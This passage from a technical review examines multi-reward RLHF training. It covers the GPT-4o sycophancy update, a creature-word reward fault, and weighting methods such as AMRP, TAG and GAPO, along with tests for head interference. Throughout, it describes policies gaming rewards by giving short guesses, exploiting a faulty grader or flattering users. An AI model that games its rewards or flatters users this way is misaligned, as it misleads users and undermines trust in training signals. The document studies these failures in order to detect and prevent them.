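No head crowded out another. Yuan and colleagues' adaptive weights raised the average of the three scores by only about half a point, because there was little imbalance to correct.

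These heads make for an easy case because a correct, coherent answer is usually helpful too, so one way of writing can score well on all three. Yuan and colleagues didn't include ArmoRM's safety head, which would sometimes have scored a refusal above an answer when the helpfulness head did the opposite.

The larger problem is that ArmoRM also graded the results, so the experiment could not have revealed a policy gaming all three heads. Yuan and colleagues report ArmoRM's scores instead of the benchmarks' usual win rates, for which a separate model compares the answers.

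### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. This is the best-documented case of one reward crowding out another in a product. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's account of the cause.

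OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models on a weighted set of reward signals, including ones for correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and brought in fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

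Suppose, as an invented example, that a flattering answer scores 1 point lower than an honest one on the primary signal and 2 points higher on user feedback. The flattering answer then gets the higher combined score once user feedback has more than a third of the total weight. This can happen even if nobody decided to reward flattery and the primary signal is as accurate as before.

Most of OpenAI's checks missed the problem:

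| Check before release | Result |
|---|---|
| Automatic tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality | Generally good |
| Safety tests, mostly for direct harm by malicious users | Did not track sycophancy |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the model |
| Hands-on use by in-house experts | Some felt the behaviour was slightly off |

The trial with users had a built-in weakness because OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data the update had added as a reward. A policy that has learned to get approval will do well on a test that measures approval, just as a policy trained to raise the scores from ArmoRM's heads will do well when those heads score it.

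The experts were the only check whose results didn't depend on a metric chosen in advance. None of them named sycophancy as the problem, and several were more concerned about a change in tone. OpenAI weighed their unease against the good metrics and released the update, a decision it later called wrong. By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear from live use. The company changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version the next day. It has since promised to test for sycophancy before each release, and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the metrics look good.

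OpenAI didn't disclose the weights, say what the primary signal consisted of, or publish a run without the thumbs data. It called its explanation an early assessment and said that several changes may have contributed. It also didn't describe the signals as heads of one model, so the incident is not evidence of interference between heads. The incident is consistent with one reward weakening another's influence on the policy, but the main evidence for that is OpenAI's own belief about the cause.

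### Goblins

According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, mentions of "goblin" in ChatGPT's answers rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The source was a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. It produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions, about 78 times as many per response as in the rest of ChatGPT's responses.

OpenAI found the cause by comparing answers from training that contained words such as "goblin" and "gremlin" with answers that didn't. Gizmodo's *The goblins came back to haunt us* reports that one reward signal scored answers that mentioned creatures higher than otherwise similar ones. The habit of mentioning creatures then spread beyond the Nerdy personality.

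This fault was in a single reward, and there is no sign that it displaced correctness or safety. But it does show how long the effects of such a fault can persist after the fault is found. OpenAI reports in *Where the goblins came from* that it retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and employees noticed the goblins as soon as they began testing it.

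## Adjusting or gating heads during policy training

If fixed weights lead a policy to optimize an easy reward and neglect a hard one, a developer can change the weights during training or withhold an auxiliary reward until a response receives the primary one. Most tests of these methods used rule-based rewards. The learned rewards in this section come from separate models for helpfulness and harm, networks that check citations, and three of ArmoRM's heads.

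### Capping a reward

A policy can push a score past the point where a higher score means a better answer. Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) proposed capping each reward at that level, in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*. The fixed weight becomes a variable called a Lagrange multiplier, which training adjusts after every batch. Li and colleagues used this version in their tests of multi-reward hacking:

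ν ← max( 0, ν + α · (τ − average auxiliary reward) )

Here ν is the weight on the auxiliary reward, τ is the target level and α is the step size. With the target and starting weight of 0.5 used there, and a step size of 0.05, if 90% of responses earn the reward, the weight falls to 0.5 + 0.05 × (0.5 − 0.9) = 0.48. Once the weight reaches zero, the policy is neither rewarded nor penalized for raising the auxiliary reward further. To make τ a true cap, a developer has to let the weight go negative, so that overshooting the target reduces the total reward.

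Finding the right cap requires a measure of quality that the policy doesn't train on, such as ratings from people. A developer can train a trial policy on the reward, collect ratings at intervals, and note the score at which the ratings stop rising. A cap found this way for one head may be wrong once several heads train the policy together, because the scores of heads with a common bias can all stop tracking quality together. A rule about length measures length perfectly at every level, so the developer can set its cap by deciding how short a response needs to be.

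Safe RLHF (Dai and colleagues, 2023) maximises the score from a helpfulness model while keeping the score from a second model, which measures harm, at or below zero. When Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran it on Mistral-7B in *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization*, helpfulness rose from 2.33 to 5.02, but harmlessness (the harm score with its sign reversed) rose only from 1.78 to 1.83. They suspect that the starting model already came close to meeting the constraint on harm, so the weight on harmlessness soon fell.

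The starting model met the limit on average, since 1.78 is above zero, but only 69% of its responses counted as harmless, and 68% did after training. A developer who cares about the worst responses therefore needs a constraint on the share of harmful ones, or a much stricter limit on the average.

A constraint can also fail because of its timing, as in the brevity runs where Qwen models had learned to guess before the weight reached zero.

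### AMRP: more weight for the reward that lags

Yuan and colleagues propose adaptive multi-reward projection (AMRP), which recalculates every weight from three signals tracked for each reward: a running average μ, a running standard deviation σ, and the latest change in the average, Δ. The mean of all the μs is μ̄, and softplus(z) = log(1 + eᶻ) is a smooth function that is always positive and rises with z.

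- Shortfall: S = softplus( 5 · (μ̄ − μ) ), which is large for a reward below the others.
- Volatility: V = 1 + σ / (μ + 0.001), which is large for a reward that varies a lot relative to its average.
- Progress: P = softplus( −5 · Δ ), which is large for a reward that is standing still or falling.

Each reward's new weight is proportional to S · V · P, and the weights average one. The constants are the same as those used for mathematics.

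Suppose all three rewards are yes-or-no, and 30% of responses are correct, 90% have the right format and 90% meet the length limit. Accuracy has just fallen by 0.01, and the other two have risen by 0.02.

| | μ | S | V | P | S · V · P | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.30 | 2.13 | 2.52 | 0.72 | 3.85 | 2.63 |
| Format | 0.90 | 0.31 | 1.33 | 0.64 | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| Length | 0.90 | 0.31 | 1.33 | 0.64 | 0.27 | 0.18 |

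Under equal weights, a wrong answer that was tidy and short earned a reward of 2, while a correct answer that was neither earned 1. With the new weights, the wrong answer earns 0.37 and the correct one earns 2.63.

The example also shows that the three signals aren't equally informative. For a yes-or-no reward, σ/μ depends only on the success rate, so V is a second measure of shortfall. P barely moves because the running average shifts only a tenth of the way towards each new batch. A batch whose accuracy is ten points below the average changes P by less than 4%.

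This makes one of the ablations hard to believe. When Yuan and colleagues removed the progress signal, accuracy on the AIME competition problems fell from 32.0 to 22.8. A signal that changes the weights by a few percent is unlikely to account for a nine-point drop. The scores again come from single runs on a small test, so much of the difference is probably due to chance.

### When the average gets worse

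These are the main results for Qwen3-4B, averaged over three sets of mathematics problems. The fourth row is DRBO, an older adaptive rule, in the version that raises the weight of whichever reward is improving fastest.

| | Accuracy | Format | Length | Average of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 55.92 | 25.58 | 56.42 | 45.97 |
| Equal weights | 37.53 | 94.36 | 94.18 | 75.35 |
| AMRP | 60.72 | 70.19 | 69.34 | 66.75 |
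| DRBO | 51.15 | 95.59 | 95.48 | 80.74 |

AMRP raised accuracy by 23 points over equal weights, but the unweighted average fell by almost nine because format and length each dropped by about 24. The equal-weight policy was trained to maximise that average, so ranking policies by it favours the equal-weight policy.

A developer can instead ask how much accuracy has to matter for AMRP to beat equal weights. If accuracy gets weight w and the other two share the rest, AMRP does better when w is above 0.51. Most people who want a mathematics model would set w well above that, but they should choose it before seeing the results. Yuan and colleagues emphasize accuracy for mathematics, where AMRP lowered the average, and the average for cited answers, where AMRP raised it.

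AMRP lost format points mostly on hard problems. It scored 86.6 for accuracy and 93.2 for format on MATH-500, but 42.7 for format on AIME. Long attempts at hard problems ran into the token limit, and a response that does so receives neither reward.

The gain over the untrained model is much less certain than the gain over equal weights. Yuan and colleagues varied the settings one at a time, and all 11 alternatives scored below the default. The alternatives' mean accuracy was 57.4, only 1.5 points above the untrained model. The default's higher score may be due to chance. With GDPO and PPO, AMRP reached 57.2 and 57.8, which also suggests that its true accuracy is nearer 57 than 61.

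### When the lagging reward is wrong

AMRP has six constants, and Yuan and colleagues used a different combination for each of their four training tasks. It therefore replaces the search for weights with a search for constants, although every setting they tried for mathematics did much better than equal weights.

A more serious problem is AMRP's assumption that a low score marks a quality the policy has neglected. A low score can also mean that a head scores strictly or that the reward is faulty. For example, the faulty grader in the multi-reward hacking experiments rewarded any negative answer. If 30% of responses were correct and 5% were negative, with no recent change in either, AMRP would give the faulty reward a weight of 1.67 and correctness 0.33, even though the faulty reward should have no influence. The weights would shift back toward correctness once most answers were negative,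 but perhaps too late to recover the lost reasoning. Yuan and colleagues didn't test a case like this, and they warn that AMRP doesn't validate the rewards it balances.

One AMRP result with learned scorers may be an example of a policy gaming a head. On ELI5, where a network scores correctness, AMRP raised a Llama model's score from 21.7 to 65.3. Tripling the untrained model's score with 800 training examples would be remarkable, and the Qwen model reached only 23.5. The same kind of network supplied both the reward and the test score, so the policy may have learned to raise that score without giving more correct answers. On ArmoRM's three heads, AMRP had little to correct.

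GRPO also limits AMRP. It divides the rewards in each group by their standard deviation. When a group has no correct answer, this cancels AMRP's smaller weights on format and length, just as it cancels small fixed weights. AMRP can therefore help only while the policy still solves some of its problems.

### CTWA: a target for each covariance

Lu and Jiang start from their covariance law, under which a reward rises only if it covaries positively with what the policy is training on. Covariance targeted weight adaptation (CTWA) measures this directly. For every prompt in a batch, it computes the covariance between each reward and the responses' advantages, as they stand after GRPO's cap on the update. It averages over prompts, smooths the result over time to get c, and compares it with a target c*:

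λ ← λ · exp( η · max(0, c* − c) )

Here λ is the reward's weight and η is the step size. For example, an accuracy reward might have a weight of 0.333, a covariance of 0.02 and a target of 0.15. A step size of 1 would raise its weight to 0.333 × e^(0.15 − 0.02) = 0.379. A reward that meets its target keeps its weight.

Raising a reward's weight helps training increase that reward because it adds more of the reward's own variance to its covariance with the total reward. In the earlier example, correctness rose once its weight passed 0.545.

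Lu and Jiang compared CTWA with the seven weighting methods they had tested on small Qwen models, using the same fixed rules for accuracy, conciseness and clarity. On Qwen3-1.7B, CTWA had the highest accuracy and competitive scores on the other two rewards. On the two Qwen2.5 models, a Lagrangian constraint scored slightly higher than CTWA on accuracy but much lower on conciseness and clarity. CTWA adds negligible computation because training already produces the rewards and advantages it uses.

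The targets were 0.15 for accuracy and 0.08 for each of the other two objectives. Lu and Jiang describe the three objectives as equally important, but accuracy's target is almost twice as high, which makes its weight grow faster. Part of CTWA's success may come from this choice of targets, which is a judgement about priorities expressed in less familiar units than weights.

The rule has two awkward cases. The first is a yes-or-no reward that is rarely earned. Such a reward's covariance with GRPO's standardised advantages can't exceed the reward's own standard deviation, which is 0.14 at a success rate of 2%. A target of 0.15 is therefore out of reach, and the weight keeps rising throughout training. The second is a reward that every response already earns. It has no spread, so its covariance is zero, the same as for a reward the policy ignores, and CTWA raises its weight too. If the policy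 has learned to be brief every time, the weight on brevity keeps growing, and the first long, correct solution is heavily penalised. AMRP would have lowered the weight in that situation.

CTWA uses the covariance of the measured score, which creates a further problem with learned heads. If a correctness head gives confident answers higher scores, its score can meet the target while true correctness falls.

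### Paying the auxiliary reward only on success

Trust-anchored gating (TAG), from Li and colleagues, changes how the rewards combine. The primary reward multiplies everything else:

R = R_P · (1 + λ · R_A) / (1 + λ)

R_P is the primary reward, R_A is the auxiliary reward, and λ is the size of the bonus. With λ = 1, a wrong answer earns 0 whether short or long, a correct long answer earns 0.5, and a correct short answer earns 1. With several auxiliary rewards, each has its own λ inside both sums.

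Here is how GRPO would treat an invented group of eight:

| Response | Number | Advantage, plain sum | Advantage, gated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and short | 1 | 1.88 | 2.33 |
| Correct and long | 1 | 0.21 | 0.90 |
| Wrong and short | 4 | 0.21 | −0.54 |
| Wrong and long | 2 | −1.46 | −0.54 |

The plain sum reinforces the four short guesses as much as the long correct solution, while the gate pushes all the wrong answers down equally. In a group where every answer is wrong, the gate gives all eight a reward of 0 and GRPO makes no update, so the cancellation that makes small weights ineffective can't occur. Rewarding the lower of the two scores also gives 0 to a short guess, but it gives 0 to a long correct answer too, so a policy that can't yet be brief isn't rewarded for being correct.

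Li and colleagues' second theorem uses the same model as their first, with the same η and ρ. Guessing and working out are equally likely to earn both rewards, and the gate no longer pays for the auxiliary reward alone. Working out therefore has the higher expected gated reward, by

(1 − η) · ρ / (1 + λ)

This is positive whenever η is below 1 and ρ is above 0, and by the theorem the policy then converges to working problems out, from any starting point and for any positive λ. The proof mirrors the first one, with the two ways of answering swapped. Plain GRPO took 10,235 updates to settle on guessing, while the gated version, from the same starting point, took 395 to settle on working problems out. But with ρ = 0.1, η = 0.95 and a less favourable start, the gated version needed 1.2 million updates.

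The guarantee for any λ depends on both ways of answering having the same chance of being short and correct, but real policies can also choose between methods for which this chance differs. Suppose a full solution is right 50% of the time and never short, while a hurried one is right 30% of the time and always short. With λ = 1, the full solution gets an average reward of 0.25 and the hurried one gets 0.30. In general, the hurried method gets more reward if its accuracy is more than 1/(1 + λ) of the full method's. Wrong answers get no reward under the gate, but a policy can still increase its reward by giving up accuracy for brevity.

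### Choosing the primary reward by trial runs

Developers usually know which reward is primary, but Li and colleagues also offer a way to choose it automatically. They train a separate trial policy on each reward alone for 300 steps and measure how far each has drifted from the original model:

drift = average of log( p_trial(y) / p_original(y) ) ÷ average number of tokens

Here y is a response written by the trial policy. The reward with the smallest drift becomes the primary one. The idea is that gaming a reward usually takes behaviour that the original model almost never produced, such as giving a bare number in place of a solution, and such behaviour makes the ratio large. Each trial run used about 7.5% as many prompts as a full run.

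In all eight combinations of Qwen model and auxiliary reward that Li and colleagues tested, the correctness run drifted less than the auxiliary run, by a factor of 2.8 to 23. Drift has to be measured on responses from the trial policy. When they measured it on the original model's responses instead, the 4B model's brevity run appeared to have drifted less than its correctness run (0.15 against 0.68), because the original model never writes the nine-token guesses that would reveal the drift.

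Li and colleagues acknowledge that small drift doesn't prove a reward is trustworthy. A reward that gives every response the same score produces zero advantages and therefore no drift, so the procedure would select it. The gate would then always be open, and the policy would train on the auxiliary reward alone. A safety head could come close to this case on harmless prompts by giving nearly every response the same score.

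### What the gate achieved

The two mathematics experiments and the first programming experiment gave these results, all with λ = 1. The figures are pass@4.

| | Correctness only | Gated | What happened to the auxiliary quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brevity, 1.7B | 0.481 | 0.453 | 328 tokens fell to 220 |
| Brevity, 4B | 0.634 | 0.581 | 310 tokens fell to 175 |
| Negative answers, 1.7B | 0.481 | 0.494 | 3.6% negative, then 3.3% |
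| Negative answers, 4B | 0.634 | 0.632 | 3.9% negative, then 4.1% |
| Fast programs, 1.7B | 0.325 | 0.355 | 359 ms fell to 307 |
| Fast programs, 4B | 0.593 | 0.595 | 486 ms fell to 434 |

With the brevity reward, the 4B model's answers became 44% shorter and its score fell by about five points. No other combination of the two rewards did nearly as well there. With the faulty reward for negative answers, the gate preserved correctness and the policy didn't learn the fault. When all three mathematics rewards were used at once, the 4B model was right on 45.2% of single attempts, compared with 50.3% when trained on correctness alone and 1.8% when trained on a plain sum of the rewards.

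After gated training, 55% of the smaller model's responses were short, and 39% of all its responses were both short and wrong, compared with 7% after training on correctness alone. Overall accuracy barely changed (28.2% against 31.0%), so most of the additional short wrong answers replaced long wrong ones. A user is less likely to spot an error when the answer doesn't show its working.

The Llama models lost more accuracy when their answers got shorter, falling from 76.6% to 65.7% for the smaller model and 62.7% for the larger. These results are not far above those with the Lagrangian constraint, which kept both models above 60%. This fits the calculation for hurried solutions. Lowering λ should make the trade-off stricter, but in a sweep on Qwen3-1.7B, values from 0.25 to 4 all gave accuracies between 25.4% and 28.2%, with no clear trend.

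### Gating with learned heads

Every reward in these tests was a yes-or-no rule. Learned heads give continuous scores, so the gate never fully closes. For example, a correctness head might give a careful long answer 0.9 and a sloppy short one 0.5. With λ = 1, the gated rewards are 0.45 and 0.50, so the sloppy answer gets the higher reward.

Bradley-Terry scores cause a worse problem because they can be negative. If a response scores −2 for correctness, the formula gives −2 when it is short and −1 when it is long, so brevity lowers the reward. A developer would first have to turn the score into a pass or fail, perhaps with a reference score for each prompt like the ones Wang, Nagpal and colleagues used. But with a threshold of 0.7, for example, an answer at 0.71 gets the full bonus and one at 0.69 gets nothing, so small scoring errors near the threshold have large effects on the reward.

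A policy can also game the head that controls the gate. In the earlier example, working a problem out is right 60% of the time, while guessing is always short but never right. With an accurate rule as the gate and λ = 1, working out earns 0.30 and guessing earns 0. If a learned head replaces the rule and passes 40% of guesses because they sound confident, guessing earns 0.40 and the policy should switch to it. A λ below 0.5 would prevent the switch, but no λ would if the head passed more than 60% of guesses. Because gating makes the whole reward depend on one head, it suits a primary reward that is hard to fool. Developers have such a reward for mathematics and programming, but for advice or essays they would have to rely on a learned head whose faults they may not know.

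The trial runs wouldn't reliably expose those faults. The original model already produces longer answers, lists and a more confident tone, so a policy could exploit a head that rewards them and still drift very little from that model.

### Combining gradients instead of scores

GAPO (gradient-adaptive policy optimisation) leaves the scores alone and computes a separate gradient for each. It builds on MGDA, whose shortest weighted sum of gradients improves every objective by the same amount. Li and colleagues consider this a fault when one objective is nearly finished and another has far to go. GAPO first rescales each gradient gᵢ:

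gᵢ′ = gᵢ / ‖gᵢ‖ᵖ

It then applies MGDA to the rescaled gradients. The exponent p is 1 or 2. The improvement in each objective is then proportional to ‖gᵢ‖ᵖ, so objectives with long gradients improve more. For the update directions (3, 0) and (−1, 1) used earlier, the results are:

| | Step | Gain for objective 1 | Gain for objective 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MGDA | (0.18, 0.71) | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| GAPO, p = 1 | (0.15, 0.35) | 0.44 | 0.21 |
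| GAPO, p = 2 | (0.09, 0.15) | 0.26 | 0.06 |

Only the ratio within each row matters, because the learning rate sets the overall step size. Neither objective gets worse in any row.

With two objectives and p = 1, both rescaled gradients have length one, and the shortest mixture of two vectors of equal length is always half of each. GAPO therefore gives the two objectives equal weight in the update direction. In a variant, P-GAPO, the developer chooses the weights.

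The experiments used PPO on Mistral-7B, with the same two learned models that Safe RLHF uses. Higher is better in both columns:

| | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2.33 | 1.78 |
| Helpfulness reward only | 9.52 | −11.77 |
| Harmlessness reward only | −7.21 | 13.05 |
| MGDA | 7.34 | 5.94 |
| GAPO, p = 1 | 7.48 | 7.92 |
| GAPO, p = 2 | 7.67 | 6.81 |

The learned rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness do conflict, unlike the three ArmoRM heads, and GAPO kept most of the helpfulness while raising harmlessness well above its starting point. These scores came from the same reward models that trained the policies. As an outside check, GPT-4o judged responses to 129 ordinary prompts and 83 designed to provoke harmful answers, and it also favoured GAPO with p = 1 over Safe RLHF. In one printed example, a user asks for the surface area of a 20-sided die. Only the GAPO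 policy works from the area of a triangular face, but it makes an arithmetic error and gives 43.3 instead of 8.7.

P-GAPO did better than a weighted sum of scores when the two objectives had similar weights, and slightly worse when one had 80% of the weight. A developer with a clear main goal therefore gains little from it.

Storing a full gradient for each objective takes a lot of memory. For a seven-billion-parameter model, two gradients contain 14 billion numbers, and each further objective adds seven billion. Li and colleagues avoided this by using only the gradients of the policy's last layer to set the weights. This assumes that conflict in the last layer resembles conflict in the rest of the network, which is not guaranteed.

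The theory also doesn't protect a primary reward. GAPO guarantees that training moves towards a Pareto optimal policy, where no objective can improve without another getting worse. If no response can be both short and correct, a policy that always gives a short guess is Pareto optimal, because any move towards correct answers would lower its perfect score for brevity.

### The methods side by side

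| Method | What it assumes | Settings to choose | Where researchers have tested it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lagrangian constraint | The developer knows the right level for each constrained reward, and the average is what matters | Targets, starting weight, step size | Rules for mathematics; learned models of helpfulness and harm |
| AMRP | Scores share a scale, and a low score means the policy has neglected something | Strength of three signals, smoothing, update interval, a small constant | Rules for mathematics; citation networks; three ArmoRM heads |
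| CTWA | Updates are small, and measured scores follow true quality | A covariance target for each reward, smoothing, step size | Rules for mathematics, models up to 1.7B |
| TAG | One reward is primary, gives a clear pass or fail, and is hard to game | Bonus size, length of trial runs | Rules for mathematics and programming, models from 1.7B to 30B |
| GAPO | Last-layer gradients stand for the whole network, and a long gradient means more room to improve | The exponent p, or preference weights | Learned models of helpfulness and harm, one 7B model |

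## Tests that reveal interference and gaming

The combined reward rises both when a policy improves and when it games a head, so a developer needs other measurements to tell the two apart. Some tests check the learned heads before any policy trains on them. The rest follow the policy during training, and most of the evidence for those tests comes from fixed rules rather than learned heads. About half of the procedure comes from published work, and the rest is inferred from its findings.

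### Comparing each head with a model of its own

To test for interference, a developer can train a separate single-head reward model for each attribute, using the same marks and the same starting network, and then score the same held-out pairs with the single-head model and with the matching head of the joint model. Tanwar and Atanasova used this design for mixed training data, and it extends easily to heads. If the backbone is frozen and the heads are linear, the two sets of scores will be identical, so the developer can skip the test.

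The main difficulty in comparing accuracy is telling real differences from noise, since two runs that differ only in their random seed can end up a few points apart. With three seeds for each kind of model, a simple rule is to suspect interference in a head when every joint run scores below every single-head run. If joint training made no difference, this would happen by chance one time in 20. A developer with 19 heads would then have a 62% chance of at least one false alarm if the heads' results were independent, so any head that fails needs retesting with new seeds.

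Retention is the share of the single-head model's correct answers that the joint head also gets right. It needs a baseline too, which a second single-head run provides. If the second run retains 85% of the first run's correct answers and the joint head retains 75%, only the ten-point gap is evidence of interference.

The last measure is the margin, the average gap between the scores of the better and the worse response. Suppose it is 0.40 for the single-head model and 0.25 for the joint head. A weight of 0.5 on the joint head's score then has about the same effect as a weight of 0.31 on the single-head model's score, even if both models rank every pair correctly.

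These tests don't reveal errors that both models share. If annotators preferred long answers, the joint head and the single-head model will both have learned to prefer them.

### Removing one head at a time

Suppose the safety head ranks 71% of its pairs correctly when trained alone and 64% in a model with five heads. To find the cause, a developer can retrain the joint model five times, leaving out a different head each time. If safety accuracy returns to 70% without the helpfulness head but stays near 64% without the coherence head, helpfulness training is the likely cause. This step is an inference from the work on mixed data.

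Training without one head at a time can miss damage that two heads do together. If helpfulness and coherence training both change the backbone in the same harmful way, safety barely recovers when only one of them is removed. Heads with strongly correlated scores should therefore also be removed together. Removing a head also removes its training examples, so the problem may come from an unusual dataset rather than the attribute.

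### Correlations between heads and with length

A developer can next score several responses to each prompt, calculate how strongly each pair of heads' scores correlates among responses to the same prompt, and compare the results with the correlations between annotators' marks. If the marks for correctness and coherence correlate at 0.5 but the two heads' scores correlate at 0.95, both heads have probably learned the same general impression of quality.

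Some increase is normal, because random marking errors weaken the correlation between marks. If 70% of the variance in each set of marks reflects real differences, a measured correlation of 0.5 would be about 0.71 (0.5 / 0.7) without the errors.

The same calculation, with length in place of the second head's score, shows whether a head favours long answers. People sometimes have good reason to prefer the longer answer, so the correlation is alarming when it is stronger for the head's scores than for the marks. Published work measures the correlation with length within prompts, but comparing it with the marks is an inference. It is worth repeating the calculation for each kind of prompt, because opposite preferences can cancel out in the combined result.

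### Pairs that differ in one quality

Good qualities tend to occur together in ordinary responses, so a correlation between a head's score and one quality can't show what the head responds to. A better test changes one quality of a response and keeps the rest the same.

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) reports such a test on two heads. The benchmark has 1,327 prompts, each with a correct and an incorrect response in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting. In one pair, the correct response says that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition, and the incorrect one says it illustrates entanglement. A reward model with eight billion parameters gave the correct response 4.48 and the incorrect one 4.47, but it gave a longer version of the incorrect response 4.66.

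Liu and colleagues tested the correctness and verbosity scores of Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, a large NVIDIA model. An error should lower only the correctness score, and extra detail should raise only the verbosity score. The correctness scores separated good responses from bad ones on safety prompts, but the scores of the two groups overlapped heavily in mathematics and code. They conclude that the model has difficulty separating correctness from other factors in those two domains.

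The overlap could also occur because the correctness head can't detect errors in code. The change in score within each pair helps distinguish the two explanations. If the score stays the same after either edit, the head can't detect the error. If the correctness score rises with length, the head has learned to reward length. The style variants are an imperfect test because the concise ones are summaries. In the chat section they average 40 tokens, against 351 or more for the detailed correct ones, so it's reasonable for a helpfulness head to score them differently.

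For qualities that RM-Bench doesn't cover, a developer can ask a language model to rewrite responses. The trouble is that language models change other things as well. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, note that GPT-4o nearly always corrects typos, whatever the instruction. Their remedy is to rewrite twice. Here is an invented example, in which a positive tone is worth 0.2 to the head and fixing the typos is worth 0.3:

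| Version | Tone | Typos | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Negative | Yes | 1.0 |
| Rewrite | Positive | No | 1.5 |
| Rewrite of the rewrite | Negative | No | 1.3 |

Comparing the original with the first rewrite gives an effect of 0.5, mostly from the typos. Comparing the two rewrites gives 0.2, the effect of tone alone. Reber and colleagues observed this problem in ArmoRM. Its reward distribution shifted after they rewrote HH-RLHF responses to reverse their sentiment and then rewrote them back.

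They prove that the method gives the right average effect under two assumptions. The rewriter's side effects must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and they must add the same amount to the score whether or not the response has the quality in question. I doubt the first assumption holds for correctness, because a language model may add an explanation when it repairs an error but probably won't when it inserts one.

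*RATE* measures effects on a reward model's overall score. Applying it to every head is an inference, but an easy one, since the procedure works for any function that scores a response. The results then form a grid, with one row for each edit and one column for each head. These invented figures are average changes in standard deviations of each head's scores:

| Edit | Helpfulness | Correctness | Safety |
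|---|---|---|---|
| Replace a drug dose with a wrong one | −0.5 | −1.1 | −0.6 |
| Remove a necessary warning | −0.1 | 0.0 | −0.9 |
| Add Markdown headings | +0.3 | **+0.4** | 0.0 |

A wrong dose also makes an answer less helpful and more dangerous, so all three scores should fall. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) allows for this by defining an ideal rewrite as one that changes one quality and whatever else that change causes. Adding headings doesn't make an answer more correct, so the +0.4 for correctness is the alarming entry.

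*DynaCF* (2026) gives two formulas for the size of such a fault. Let m be the gap between the chosen and the rejected response's scores, and m′ the gap after a rewrite that changes only the surface of the chosen response:

margin change = | m − m′ |

preference flip = 1 if m′ < 0, otherwise 0

If formatting accounts for most of a correctness head's preference, m might fall from 0.8 to −0.1 after the rewrite, which is a change of 0.9 and counts as a flip. The flip formula also counts pairs that the head ranked wrongly before the rewrite, so a developer should apply it only to pairs the head had ranked correctly. When no valid rewrite exists, *DynaCF* sets its sensitivity score to zero, the same score that perfect stability would produce.

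### What benchmarks show about individual heads

RM-Bench summarizes its nine style combinations in three accuracy figures. In the hard set, the incorrect response always has the more elaborate style. Nemotron-4-340B-Reward scored 81.0% on the easy set and 56.1% on the hard one. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, which had the highest average, fell from 89.0% to 46.6%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

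*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests reward models on 1,865 prompts in six domains: factuality, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and questions with several right answers. In most domains, the model has to score one good response above three bad ones, so random guessing is right 25% of the time.

Both benchmarks are useful for a combined reward, but a domain isn't an attribute. A high mathematics score doesn't show that the correctness head works, because the helpfulness head may be doing the ranking. A developer can score the items with one head at a time, but some of the results are easy to misread:

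- RM-Bench's safety section has 284 prompts that a chatbot should refuse and 157 that it should answer. According to *Patterning in Practice* (2026), the official scoring pools them by number of examples. A head that always prefers a refusal would therefore get 64% without judging safety at all.
- Each safety item in RewardBench 2 has one response that doesn't comply with the request and three that do. The same crude head could come close to a perfect score.
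- The mathematics section of RewardBench 2 has 183 prompts. At 70% accuracy the standard error, the typical size of a chance deviation, is 3.4 points, so a three-point difference between two heads means little.

The questions with several right answers could also be used to measure noise in individual heads, though this is my inference, and Malik and colleagues didn't score heads separately. One prompt asks for a color of the rainbow, and the benchmark checks whether the gap in scores between right and wrong answers exceeds the spread among the right ones. A safety head should give all the answers, including the wrong ones, about the same score. Any spread in its scores is noise, which methods that normalise each head would then magnify.

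RewardBench 2 scores predict the results of best-of-16 sampling better than the results of PPO training. Across 113 reward models, the score correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the responses selected from 16 candidates. In PPO training with 17 reward models, those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies. Some of the highest-scoring models produced much worse policies because they had started from a different base model than the policy. Malik and colleagues say accuracy is necessary for good training but not sufficient.

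RM-Bench scores had a correlation of 0.55 with policy results (p = 0.07), based on only four reward models. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports a correlation of 0.77 for its own benchmark and suggests that a reward model's worst results may predict policy training better than its average. If that holds for heads, a correctness head that fails on code needs attention even when its average is excellent.

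### What reward-lens found inside ArmoRM

*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) examines where in a network a preference forms. It compares ArmoRM with a single-score Skywork model of the same size on about 695 RewardBench pairs. Its basic tool multiplies the features after each of the 32 layers by the final head's coefficients, which gives a provisional score at every depth. Nadaf records the depth at which the gap between the two responses' scores first reaches half its final size.

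| Quality | Skywork, depth | ArmoRM, depth | ArmoRM, final gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.10 |
| Helpfulness | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.08 |
| Verbosity | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.05 |
| Correctness | 0.91 | 0.64 | 0.02 |

Preferences formed earlier in ArmoRM and varied more from pair to pair. Nadaf attributes this to its many heads and its gating network, but that is doubtful. ArmoRM's backbone was already frozen when the heads were trained, so they can't have changed it. By default, the software also averages the 19 heads' coefficients and leaves out the gating network. The smaller a pair's final gap was, the earlier ArmoRM's preference formed, without exception. Half of a tiny gap is easy to cross by accident in an early layer, which could produce the whole pattern.

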